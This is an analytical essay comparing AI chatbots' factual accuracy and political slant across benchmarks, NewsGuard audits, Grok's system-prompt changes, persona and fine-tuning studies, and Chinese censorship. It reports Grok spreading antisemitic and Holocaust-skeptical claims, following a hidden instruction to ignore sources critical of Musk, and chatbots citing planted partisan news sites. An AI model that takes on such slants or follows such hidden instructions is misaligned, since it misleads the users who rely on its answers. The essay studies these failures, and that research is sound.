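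Suzgun and colleagues had a model write each question from a BBC article published that day. Each question had five options, only one of which matched the article, and every chatbot could search the web. Jordanov, who works for the fact-checking platform Lenz, used claims that Lenz's users had submitted and Lenz had rewritten in neutral language. The models had to reply with only one of four labels (True, Mostly True, Misleading or False), and only two of the five models could search the web. Nobody had established the right answers, so Jordanov could measure disagreement but not accuracy.

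Lenz ran a new version of *Beyond Benchmarks* in July, with new claims and newer models, including Grok. This time every model could search, and each wrote a few sentences of reasoning before choosing one of five defined labels.

Three other organisations ran tests in 2026. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put 3,136 prompts about the news to four chatbots (*Introducing NewsBench*). Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about viral claims just before publishing its own articles on them. Just Facts, a research group, wrote 100 questions to draw out falsehoods popular on the left or the right, and Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) reports the results.

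| Test | Systems | Who chose the questions | Web search | Answers | What counted against a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Two Gemini and two GPT models, Claude, Grok | The researchers' software, from BBC articles | On | Five options | A wrong option |
| Jordanov, May | GPT, Claude, Gemini with and without search, Perplexity's Sonar | Lenz users | On for two of five | Four labels | Differing from the other models |
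| *Beyond Benchmarks*, July | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Sonar, Grok | Lenz users | On | Five labels, with reasons | Differing from the other models |
| Forum AI | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Forum AI | Answers cited web pages | Free text | Any factual error |
| Full Fact | Three Gemini models, ChatGPT, Grok | Full Fact's reporters | Some answers cited web pages | Free text | A major error |
| Issues & Insights | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Just Facts | Unclear | Multiple choice | A wrong option |

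Lenz, Forum AI and Full Fact gain if readers conclude that chatbots need outside checking. The news test came mainly from Stanford University, although two of its authors also have ties to Together AI, an AI company.

### Which claims produce agreement

Some of the disagreement in the May test was only about labels. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* pointed to the claim that all almonds come from California, which four models called False and Claude called Misleading. Jordanov's method counts this as a split, although readers would have learned the same thing about almonds from either answer.

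In more serious splits, at least one model rated a claim True while another rated it False. This happened on 211 of the 1,000 claims in May, but on only 34 of the 997 claims that all five models rated in July. Letting the models search and reason may have helped, but Lenz also changed the claims, models and labels, and warns against comparing the two sets of figures.

The July models agreed most when a claim was plainly true or false. All five agreed about half the time when a majority chose True or False, but on only 5% to 11% of claims when a majority chose one of the three labels in between. Verdicts were at least two labels apart on 13% of claims about history, the lowest share for any topic, and on 30% of claims about health, the highest. They were that far apart on 3% of the 451 claims where every model rated its own confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10.

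People also struggle with the middle labels. The assistants' Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.639 in May and 0.77 in July. Human annotators of AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims, reached 0.619 on a related measure. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the disagreement arises because claims are hard to sort into such categories.

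The models tend to disagree about claims that combine several facts, leave out context or depend on a vague word. Dates and published crime rates rarely need a label like "Mostly True", so assistants are likely to agree on last year's murder count. They are less likely to agree on whether a politician told the truth in saying that crime was "out of control".

### Why the rankings change

The high scores that Suzgun and colleagues reported also depend on well-formed questions. When they removed the answer options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70%. In another experiment, they planted a small mistake in each question, such as a wrong attribution. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary versions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%.

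Partisan users who have picked up a false story are likely to build it into their questions, and two assistants that agree on the neutral version of a question may then give very different answers. Recognising the mistake didn't guarantee a correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but got only 55% of the answers right, whereas Grok flagged 59% and got more answers right because its searches often turned up the correct facts anyway.

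Forum AI ranked the chatbots in nearly the opposite order. In the news test, GPT-5 was the weakest of the leading models and Grok was near the top, but Forum AI found factual errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's responses, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. The two tests used different model versions and different tasks. Forum AI marked whole written answers, and a single wrong date counted as an error. An answer with 20 factual statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, has about a one in three chance of containing a mistake.

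Forum AI used AI judges, which it adjusted until they matched its experts' consensus 86% of the time. Judges that differ from the experts one time in seven can measure a 9% error rate only roughly. The company also says 90% of answers about the midterm elections were flawed, but that figure includes partisan lean and citations of foreign state media as well as factual errors. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error.

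Full Fact's test covered pictures and videos more than statistics. The charity found 39 major errors in five months, but it did not publish the number of questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Some of the answers differed widely. When shown a post with an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan against the Reform UK party, Grok called it real, ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale and a Gemini model described it as the back of a bus.

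Those models may never have received the picture. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files, and had used an API, a connection for software developers, instead of ordinary ChatGPT. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when it retested them. Even so, Matthews's expectation that models would rarely disagree about what a picture shows looks too optimistic for breaking news and fake images.

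### Shared sources and shared mistakes

Assistants that rely on the same web pages can agree and still be wrong. In the news test, 71.5% of the errors happened because a chatbot found no useful source or found one that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One model, asked in Hindi, answered 10%, relying on an English-language page that gave 10–12%. Suzgun and colleagues found similar substitutions in the Hindi answers of chatbots from all four companies. Their answer key was the BBC article, so some of these "errors" may be defensible figures from another source. They still show how models with different owners can end up with the same number.

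Full Fact lists 33 mistakes that the chatbots made before it published its articles. Models from at least two companies were wrong in 15 of these cases, and in 12 of those, models from at least two companies made essentially the same mistake. For example, they said that an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly taken on the Artemis II moon mission, was real, and that a video of a gas explosion in Russia showed a fire in Belfast. Common sources may not explain all of this overlap, because a model asked whether an image is real can be wrong in only one way, and models that accept a viral caption will repeat the same false location.

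The political risk is that someone may create web pages for assistants to find. Ahead of the midterms, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving 12 partisan websites, six on each side, that looked like local newspapers. In Alaska's Senate race, for instance, the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind a site called The Alaska Navigator. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Politico published the results, which Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises.

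Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. So an assistant's sources can tilt left or right because one side publishes more, whatever the developer intended. A conservative assistant that searched the open web could easily pick up the same left-leaning pages as its rivals.

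NewsGuard counted citations, not false statements, and a partisan site may still give the correct date of a debate. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Assistants also don't all use the same sources. In NewsGuard's audit, ChatGPT cited the lookalike sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, though each chatbot gave only 24 answers. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up another group of sites, of unknown origin, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Such filtering can make assistants differ on a race even if neither company has taken a side.

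But different sources often report the same facts. In the news test, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never cited it, probably in part because the BBC restricts access by AI companies. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly.

Shared sources can also spread corrections. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real changed its answer after Full Fact published its article. Corrections did not always work, as two Gemini models kept treating the fake picture of Earth as real.

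Search has also made assistants less likely to decline to answer. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none a year later. The share of responses that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. That leaves 51% of responses in the first year and 65% in the second that answered without repeating the falsehood, so live search seems to have produced more good answers as well as more bad ones.

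### Whether disagreement follows politics

In the July Lenz test, Grok agreed with Gemini and Claude more often than they agreed with each other. If politics caused much of the disagreement over facts, we would expect Grok to agree with them less often. Grok and Gemini chose the same label for 76% of the claims, more than any other pair, while Grok and Claude did so for 74% and Claude and Gemini for 69%. A rough correction for chance, based on the models' published label shares, gives a kappa of about 0.59 for Grok with either rival and 0.52 for Claude with Gemini.

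The models had serious splits on political claims only slightly more often than on claims overall (25% compared with 23%). Perplexity's Sonar differed most from the other models, and agreed with Gemini on only 49% of claims. Much of that gap reflects how cautiously the two used the scale, since Sonar put 56% of the claims in the three middle categories and Gemini put only 16% there.

Two of the five systems in the May test were the same Gemini model with and without search, which provides a rough baseline. They agreed on 75% of the claims. Grok's agreement with Gemini and Claude in July was about as high, though the scale was different.

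*Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* (Dolan, 2025) describes a smaller test that also found agreement. Manny Rayner, a researcher at the University of South Australia, gave Grok and four other models ten contentious statements on subjects such as climate change, the age of the Earth and Donald Trump's honesty. All five reached the same verdict on nine of them. The exception was whether life arises quickly on Earth-like planets, which scientists have not settled.

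Rayner's test was easy in some respects. The ten statements formed contradictory pairs, so they covered only about five questions, and most had an overwhelming scientific consensus on one side. Rayner also told every model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant". His results show that Grok could recognise the consensus when asked for the evidence, but an ordinary user might not ask that way.

Fact checks on X show how assistants behave when ordinary users choose the questions. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both had rated the same post, the two assistants agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one rated a claim true and the other false. Levitz cites a study of fact checks by these two assistants and reports that they agreed in most cases. If he means this study,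 that is correct, but only barely.

The researchers also compared the two assistants with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. The professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Versions of Grok tested through an API agreed with the professionals about as often as the professionals agreed with one another. Both assistants rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, so Grok was not systematically siding with Republicans, although a smaller slant could still have affected its ratings.

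### Leaning left or right without more errors

The assistants differ far more in the arguments they present. The Washington Post's June test used questions about issues such as the electoral college and the death penalty, and Schaul scored which side's arguments appeared in the 30-word answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43% for Claude, 40% for Grok and 7% for Gemini. These differences could exist even if every answer were factually correct.

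Even the political ranking depends on how the assistants are tested. Gab's Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers to the Post, but it had given conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings quizzes. The Post used an API and supplied its own system prompt, which may have replaced some of the instructions that make Arya conservative.

Forum AI scored accuracy and neutrality separately. When ChatGPT's answers weren't neutral, they leaned left about 16 times as often as right, and Claude's did so 13 times as often. Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. Political lean doesn't seem to explain the models' factual errors, because ChatGPT and Claude both leaned left, yet ChatGPT made the fewest errors and Claude made almost as many as Grok.

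Such a test may have little to do with facts, as one pair of prompts shows. Forum AI gave the chatbots one statement that voter ID laws protect democracy and another that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times, ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it was given, and Claude and Gemini discussed both without endorsing either. All four could have given these answers while citing the same figures on voter fraud and on how many people lack identification.

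These totals can't rule out a partisan gap in facts, because two assistants with the same error rate may make opposite mistakes.

### Two signs of a partisan gap

Each question in Just Facts' test targeted a falsehood from one side, so the test shows which side each error favoured. One question asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Trump has said (it does not). Another asked whether government funding per college student has fallen since 2000, as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren have suggested. Just Facts says that funding has risen by 31% after inflation and that the senators left out federal money.

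Issues & Insights reports accuracy in percentages. Together with the total of 74 wrong answers, they fit a test with 67 questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods and 33 aimed at right-wing ones. The number of wrong answers would then be as follows:

| Model | Wrong on 33 questions aimed at right-wing falsehoods | Wrong on 67 questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2 | 17 |
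| Gemini | 3 | 16 |
| Claude | 3 | 13 |
| Grok | 9 | 11 |

Fragmentation would produce this pattern. Comparing the three mainstream models with one another gives a rough baseline. Their error counts on the right-wing falsehoods differ by only one, while Grok made at least six more errors than any of them. Grok also made the fewest errors on the left-wing falsehoods. Still, it rejected 24 of the 33 right-wing ones, so most of its answers matched those of the other models.

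A difference of six questions could be partly luck, and the only gap that Just Facts found statistically significant was between ChatGPT's scores on the two kinds of question. The choice of questions also matters, since twice as many targeted the left as the right. Just Facts' judgements may reflect a conservative outlook too. In a follow-up exchange, it asked Claude whether the death rate in the main COVID-19 vaccine trials was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. Claude answered "Vaccine", which Just Facts classed as a right-wing falsehood because the 13% difference was not statistically significant. When Claude added that real-world evidence had overwhelmingly reversed the finding, Just Facts called that a left-wing falsehood, a judgement that many medical researchers would dispute.

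Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found a clearer gap, but on a single statement. They asked more than 25 model versions to rate the statement's scientific credibility from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about how evolution favours helping relatives, then extended them to the unsupported conclusion that migration erodes an ethnic group's genetic interests. The controls were a basic statement of evolutionary theory and a long-rejected theory of inheritance. On average, all the models rated the first control at 95 or more and the second at 5 or less, so general ignorance of biology cannot explain the gap.

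In November 2025, the standard Fast versions of Grok, which powered the assistant on X, gave the ethnonationalist statement average scores of 70 to 75. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave it between 15 and 45. But Grok 3 and the ordinary Grok 4 gave it 30 and 24, so scores varied as much among Grok models as between companies. Three months later, one Fast version still gave it 75 through the API, but on the web it answered 0 in 13 of 15 attempts.

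Refusals also varied between the web and the API. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 attempts on the web but rated it 25 every time through the API, so a study that used only one of them would have missed the difference.

Scarso and colleagues come closest to separating a politically relevant difference from ordinary error, because the models agreed on the controls. Their result doesn't show how often such differences occur, and a score for a statement that mixes accepted and rejected ideas is harder to interpret than a wrong date. It is also unclear whether anyone at xAI intended the difference. None of these factual tests compared a partisan assistant with an otherwise identical model, and none included Arya or Truth Search AI.

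## Can a developer change a model's politics without changing its facts?

The missing comparison would change one model's politics and test its answers to factual questions before and after. Grok offers something close, because xAI has rewritten its system prompt several times and published the text. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how, in 2025, the newspaper put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under its past prompts. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

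So xAI could change Grok's opinions but could not control the changes very well. Later changes moved the answers back towards neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*. The questions came from a survey of ideology, so the answers reveal little about whether Grok's facts changed. But Digital Watch also mentions that Grok began to play down right-wing violence, which is closer to a factual change because the amount of violence is partly a matter of counting attacks.

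### What Grok's prompts did to its facts

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the prompt in force during the MechaHitler episode of July 2025 invited politically incorrect claims and told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The instruction about the media concerns evidence as well as values, because a model that discounts the press has to get its account of events elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Grok soon also posted that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism", an antisemitic and false claim about who activists are. Musk blamed Grok's eagerness to please its users, so the prompt may not have been the only cause.

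Two months earlier, Grok had said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis murdered about 6 million Jews. It had also brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and taxes. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The instruction evidently also affected answers on other subjects, where its effect was obvious to users.

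In February 2025, Grok was instructed to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Users found out only because they asked Grok to show its reasoning while questioning it about misinformation on X. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had withdrawn the instruction.

Grok's answers on climate also shifted that spring, before the July prompt. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that when Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet, it cited the American science agencies NOAA and NASA, then countered them with the arguments of people who play down the danger. ChatGPT and Gemini said yes to the same question. When a reporter asked Grok, it said the urgency "depends on perspective, geography, and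 timeframe".

Most of this slant comes from what Grok includes and leaves out. Théo Alves Da Costa, an AI engineer who runs a French nonprofit, said that Grok also made misleading claims roughly 10% of the time and that no other major model did, but the article does not explain how he measured this. By November, Hausfather found Grok surprisingly consistent on climate science. Either xAI had undone the shift or the two climate scientists applied different standards.

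### Grok's choice of sources

A model can also pick up its owner's politics from what it reads while answering. In July 2025 the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 about Israel and the Palestinians, and 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* notes that the system prompt did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources from all sides. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and had inferred from this whose opinion to give. xAI then added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025).

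Sources still mattered a great deal in late 2026. On 21 October, Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, asking three times per race and telling the models not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when GPT chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat 1,082 times out of 1,111 (97%), while Grok chose the Republican 952 times out of 1,038 (92%).

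Convovo then turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Because the researchers changed two things at once, the missing search results may not explain all the refusals. But Grok's searches had been returning partisan material. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide turned up in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. The researchers also noticed that some Grok requests contained instructions they had not written, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

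Choosing whom to vote for is a value judgement, and these percentages measure picks, not errors in the reasons given for them. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect ChatGPT. 林 notes that both companies' chat apps refused the same question.

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, traced what five models searched for and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. They found that Grok drew heavily on The New York Times, so it does not always rely on conservative sources. Perhaps it uses voter guides when asked to pick a candidate and newspapers when asked for information. If so, Grok could recommend Republicans in almost every race and still describe each race much as its rivals do.

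xAI's encyclopedia shows a different kind of slant. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it, but this held for only about half of the Democrats. The more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the author seemed, and the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Biographies of the most liberal politicians therefore moved further left. Like the Times's results, this does not look like one push to the right. It also concerns tone, not dates or votes.

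### Playing a partisan

A developer can also shift a model's opinions easily by assigning it a persona, such as "a conservative voter", in one sentence. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 200,000 invented personas on seven open models and found that the larger models' scores on a political quiz shifted more than those of smaller models.

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas, some political and some based on other traits, and set them two tasks from studies of human volunteers. One was to tell true news headlines from false ones. With a persona, the models were up to 9% worse at this than without one.

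The other task was to interpret numerical evidence, some of it on gun control. In tasks of this kind, the raw counts usually suggest the wrong conclusion. Suppose crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that banned carrying handguns, and in 45 of 50 cities that did not. The ban looks effective if you compare 150 with 45, but crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 90% of those without one. Readers who like the first conclusion may not calculate the rates, while readers who dislike it have a reason to.

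The models behaved similarly. Those with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited that persona's side. A 90% increase would raise a model's accuracy from 50% when the answer went against its persona's side to 95% when it suited that side. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

These are the largest effects Dash and colleagues found; typical effects were smaller. A model playing a partisan may also imitate the mistakes such a person might make, even though it can still answer correctly. A seller could avoid some of this by asking the model to adopt conservative priorities instead of playing a conservative character. Still, the model had the numbers it needed to find the right answer, and changing its assigned identity affected whether it did. Personas can even interfere with unrelated tasks. In *Bias Runs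 Deep* (2023), a much older model scored on average 33% lower on reasoning tests when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one.

Without a persona, models seem not to reproduce human motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law and learned which party backed it. Those who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position. No model's average answers tracked the human ones closely in any study. Many models also declined to answer, and only three gave enough responses to analyse every study.

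Pate and colleagues suggest that any "motivations" a model shows may depend heavily on the persona. But in one study they gave some models demographic profiles, and the human pattern still did not appear. Their studies asked models for opinions and ratings of arguments, which have no correct answer, so the results do not contradict the finding about headlines. The results suggest that telling an assistant which party supports a bill is less dangerous than telling the assistant it belongs to that party.

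### Training on one side's answers

Post-training affects a model more deeply than a prompt does, and the choice of examples matters. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. A model trained on such replies would learn false claims along with the political attitude.

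In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) studied the effect of training a model on defensible examples. They wrote 200 economics questions and had another model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. They then trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set. The right-leaning copy moved right and the left-leaning copy moved left on subjects the training didn't cover, such as criminal justice and the environment. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity consultant, moved a model left nearly as far as training on the left-leaning economics answers did.

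The political training barely changed the models' general ability. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original. That counts against Levitz's hope that political bias would make a model worse at paid work, though school maths tests few of the skills that paid work requires.

The model's answers were less accurate on subjects outside the training. One right-leaning copy had been trained only on defensible statements about economics. When the researchers asked it about Charles Murray, a writer on race and intelligence, it repeated pseudoscience, saying that genetics explained 70–80% of the gap between Black and white IQ scores. The original model had dismissed the idea. The researchers were looking for extreme answers and used leading questions, so this shows what can happen but not how often.

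The food-safety experiments separate tone from truth more clearly. One copy of the model was trained on accurate answers, another on the same facts in the voice of a wellness magazine, and another on false answers. The copy trained on falsehoods lost 16.2 points on the maths test and hardly ever challenged users who described dangerous delusions. The wellness copy kept its maths score, but its score for challenging delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. That score fell to 0.59 in a further model trained on supplement advertisements, whose claims were all backed by research but selected to favour the product. Training on one-sided truths therefore made a model worse at correcting other people's falsehoods, which is a serious problem for a partisan assistant whose users repeat their side's rumours.

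Commercial training might do less damage. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the leftward shift roughly halved and most of the rightward shift disappeared. Even without that data, both shifts were small on real survey questions. Putting five of the economics examples in the prompt, instead of training on them, produced most of the intended change on economics with much less spread to other subjects. A seller who wants to confine a slant to one subject might therefore do better with a prompt, despite Grok's record.

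Graham and colleagues did not measure accuracy on political facts such as crime rates or vaccine safety. The most direct way to answer this section's question would be to train matched copies of a model for each party, then test them on a long list of claims that each side would like to believe. The experiment would also need a copy trained on neutral material as a control, because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that even training on tasks such as summarising text changed models' political scores.

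### Whether training for truth changes the politics

Training a model on facts may also change its politics. Reward models score answers, and developers can use those scores in post-training. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four collections of facts on subjects such as science and everyday life, after removing the few items with political content. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one statement from the left and one from the right on the same topic.

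In 11 of 12 cases, the truth-trained models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the larger models usually leaned further. Fulay and colleagues checked whether this happened because the left-leaning statements sounded more like the true ones. A model based on short runs of words alone reproduced the lean for only one of the four collections, so the cause remains unknown.

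The results on individual topics don't fit well with the explanation that the left is right about more of the facts. The truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, where a list of science facts has little relevance, and they favoured the right on the death penalty and taxes. The models were small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Fulay and colleagues tested only the scoring models, not assistants trained with them.

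If the pattern holds for larger systems, a conservative developer who trains hard for accuracy may have to correct a leftward drift afterwards. Musk has similarly complained that "woke" ideas are hard to remove even from Grok because the internet contains so many of them. The correction need not make the model less accurate, since a developer can train it to favour lower taxes without changing its factual answers about tax rates. The danger is that a developer will take the drift as proof that the facts are biased.

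### When a government sets the limits

In China, the pressure on developers is much stronger than a sales pitch. The country's 2023 rules require companies to pass a security assessment before offering AI services to the public, and ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, with up to 100 separate conversations for each.

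Refusal was the most common form of censorship. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Pan and Xu also counted "completely inaccurate" answers, those that left out the key parts of the correct answer. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. BaiChuan refused most often, but its rate was only about 8%, so it was no less accurate than the American models when it did answer.

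This category mixes omissions with falsehoods. One Chinese model described internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, said that no official information identified him as one. A third called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may come from ordinary ignorance, since the American models made mistakes too. If their error rate is a fair baseline, ignorance does not explain 12 to 16 percentage points of DeepSeek's 22%.

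Training text explains part of the gap, because censorship has already removed much of this information from Chinese websites. But refusal rates differed less between Chinese and English within each model than they did between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the two groups of models were much closer. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the rules took effect, although its academic origins might explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the censorship.

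Less direct influence appears in how models describe people. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant figures, such as Edward Snowden, without hinting at the purpose. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and judged how favourable the writer was towards the person. American models answering in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese did so for Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

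Buyl and colleagues checked that the descriptions broadly matched Wikipedia's summaries, which means much of this difference must lie in tone and emphasis. This is good evidence that models can differ in values while agreeing on the broad facts of a person's life. Because the check screened out poor answers before the comparison, the results don't show how often the models make errors.

The claim in the title of *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) also fits the American companies less well than the national blocs. Google's model favoured figures with progressive causes and an early version of Grok favoured those who stressed national sovereignty, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". That is a reasonable view of which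 parts of Snowden's life to emphasise, but not of facts such as his year of birth.

### What a false answer costs

False answers should be hard to build into a model because facts are connected. To get consistent answers that murders fell in a year when they rose, a developer would have to change the national total, the city totals that add up to it, the rate per 100,000 people and the next year's percentage change. If the assistant can search, the developer would also have to keep it from finding the official table. The drop in maths scores after training on false food advice suggests that teaching a model falsehoods can also make it worse at unrelated tasks.

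But this problem mainly affects a developer who needs the false story to be consistent. A model that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist can still list him correctly among the Nobel laureates, and the contradiction matters only if a user sees both answers. Pan and Xu credit DeepSeek with matching the best American models in early 2025, so a high rate of political inaccuracy did not prevent it from being among the leading models. It did make DeepSeek less useful for some non-political questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

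Refusals and omissions take even less work, because the developer doesn't have to invent anything. Grok's climate answers and the supplement advertisements suggest that selecting which facts to present can be effective on its own. Outright falsehood makes the most sense for a few subjects the owner cares about, such as the owner's reputation.

China's government has also blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, which makes it less likely that anyone will notice. An American seller doesn't have that protection. When Grok followed an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk, its users could read the same reports elsewhere, and xAI withdrew the instruction after they exposed it.

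## Do people choose assistants by party, and does accuracy matter to them?

A company loses little by giving false answers if its users would stay anyway. The closest study of how people choose assistants is an experiment by Michael Heseltine and colleagues, *Political identity drives choice of large language models* (2026). All of them also worked on the simulation of sorted users by Törnberg and colleagues, whose paper reports the experiment's main results.

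The 1,884 American participants judged answers from four AI systems, including Grok and Claude, and later chose a system for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some participants saw the brand names and others saw neutral labels. The researchers also varied whether political or general-knowledge questions came first.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. The gap persisted when participants were paid, but payment may not have caused the increase, because the researchers did not assign it at random and participants had seen more of the models' answers by then.

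Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen randomly among four. The values Törnberg and colleagues derive for their simulation imply return rates of about 65% without brand names and 77% with them. Brand names seem to add some loyalty, but most people returned to a preferred model even when they could not see its name. They may have liked its politics or thought it wrote better answers.

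### Trust or a taste for confirmation

A Republican may pick Grok because he enjoys having his views confirmed or because he thinks it is right more often. The two economic models of slanted news differ on which of these motives explains people's choice of news. Paying people to be accurate only partly separates the two motives.

Suppose someone who prefers Grok expects it to answer 80% of questions correctly and Claude 70%, and he earns $1 for each correct answer. He then expects to earn 10 cents more per question with Grok, so payment strengthens his preference for it. If he expects the reverse but enjoys Grok's answers more, choosing Grok costs him 10 cents per question, and he will switch to Claude unless the enjoyment is worth more than that. If he thinks the two are equally accurate, payment gives him no reason to switch, however much he likes being agreed with.

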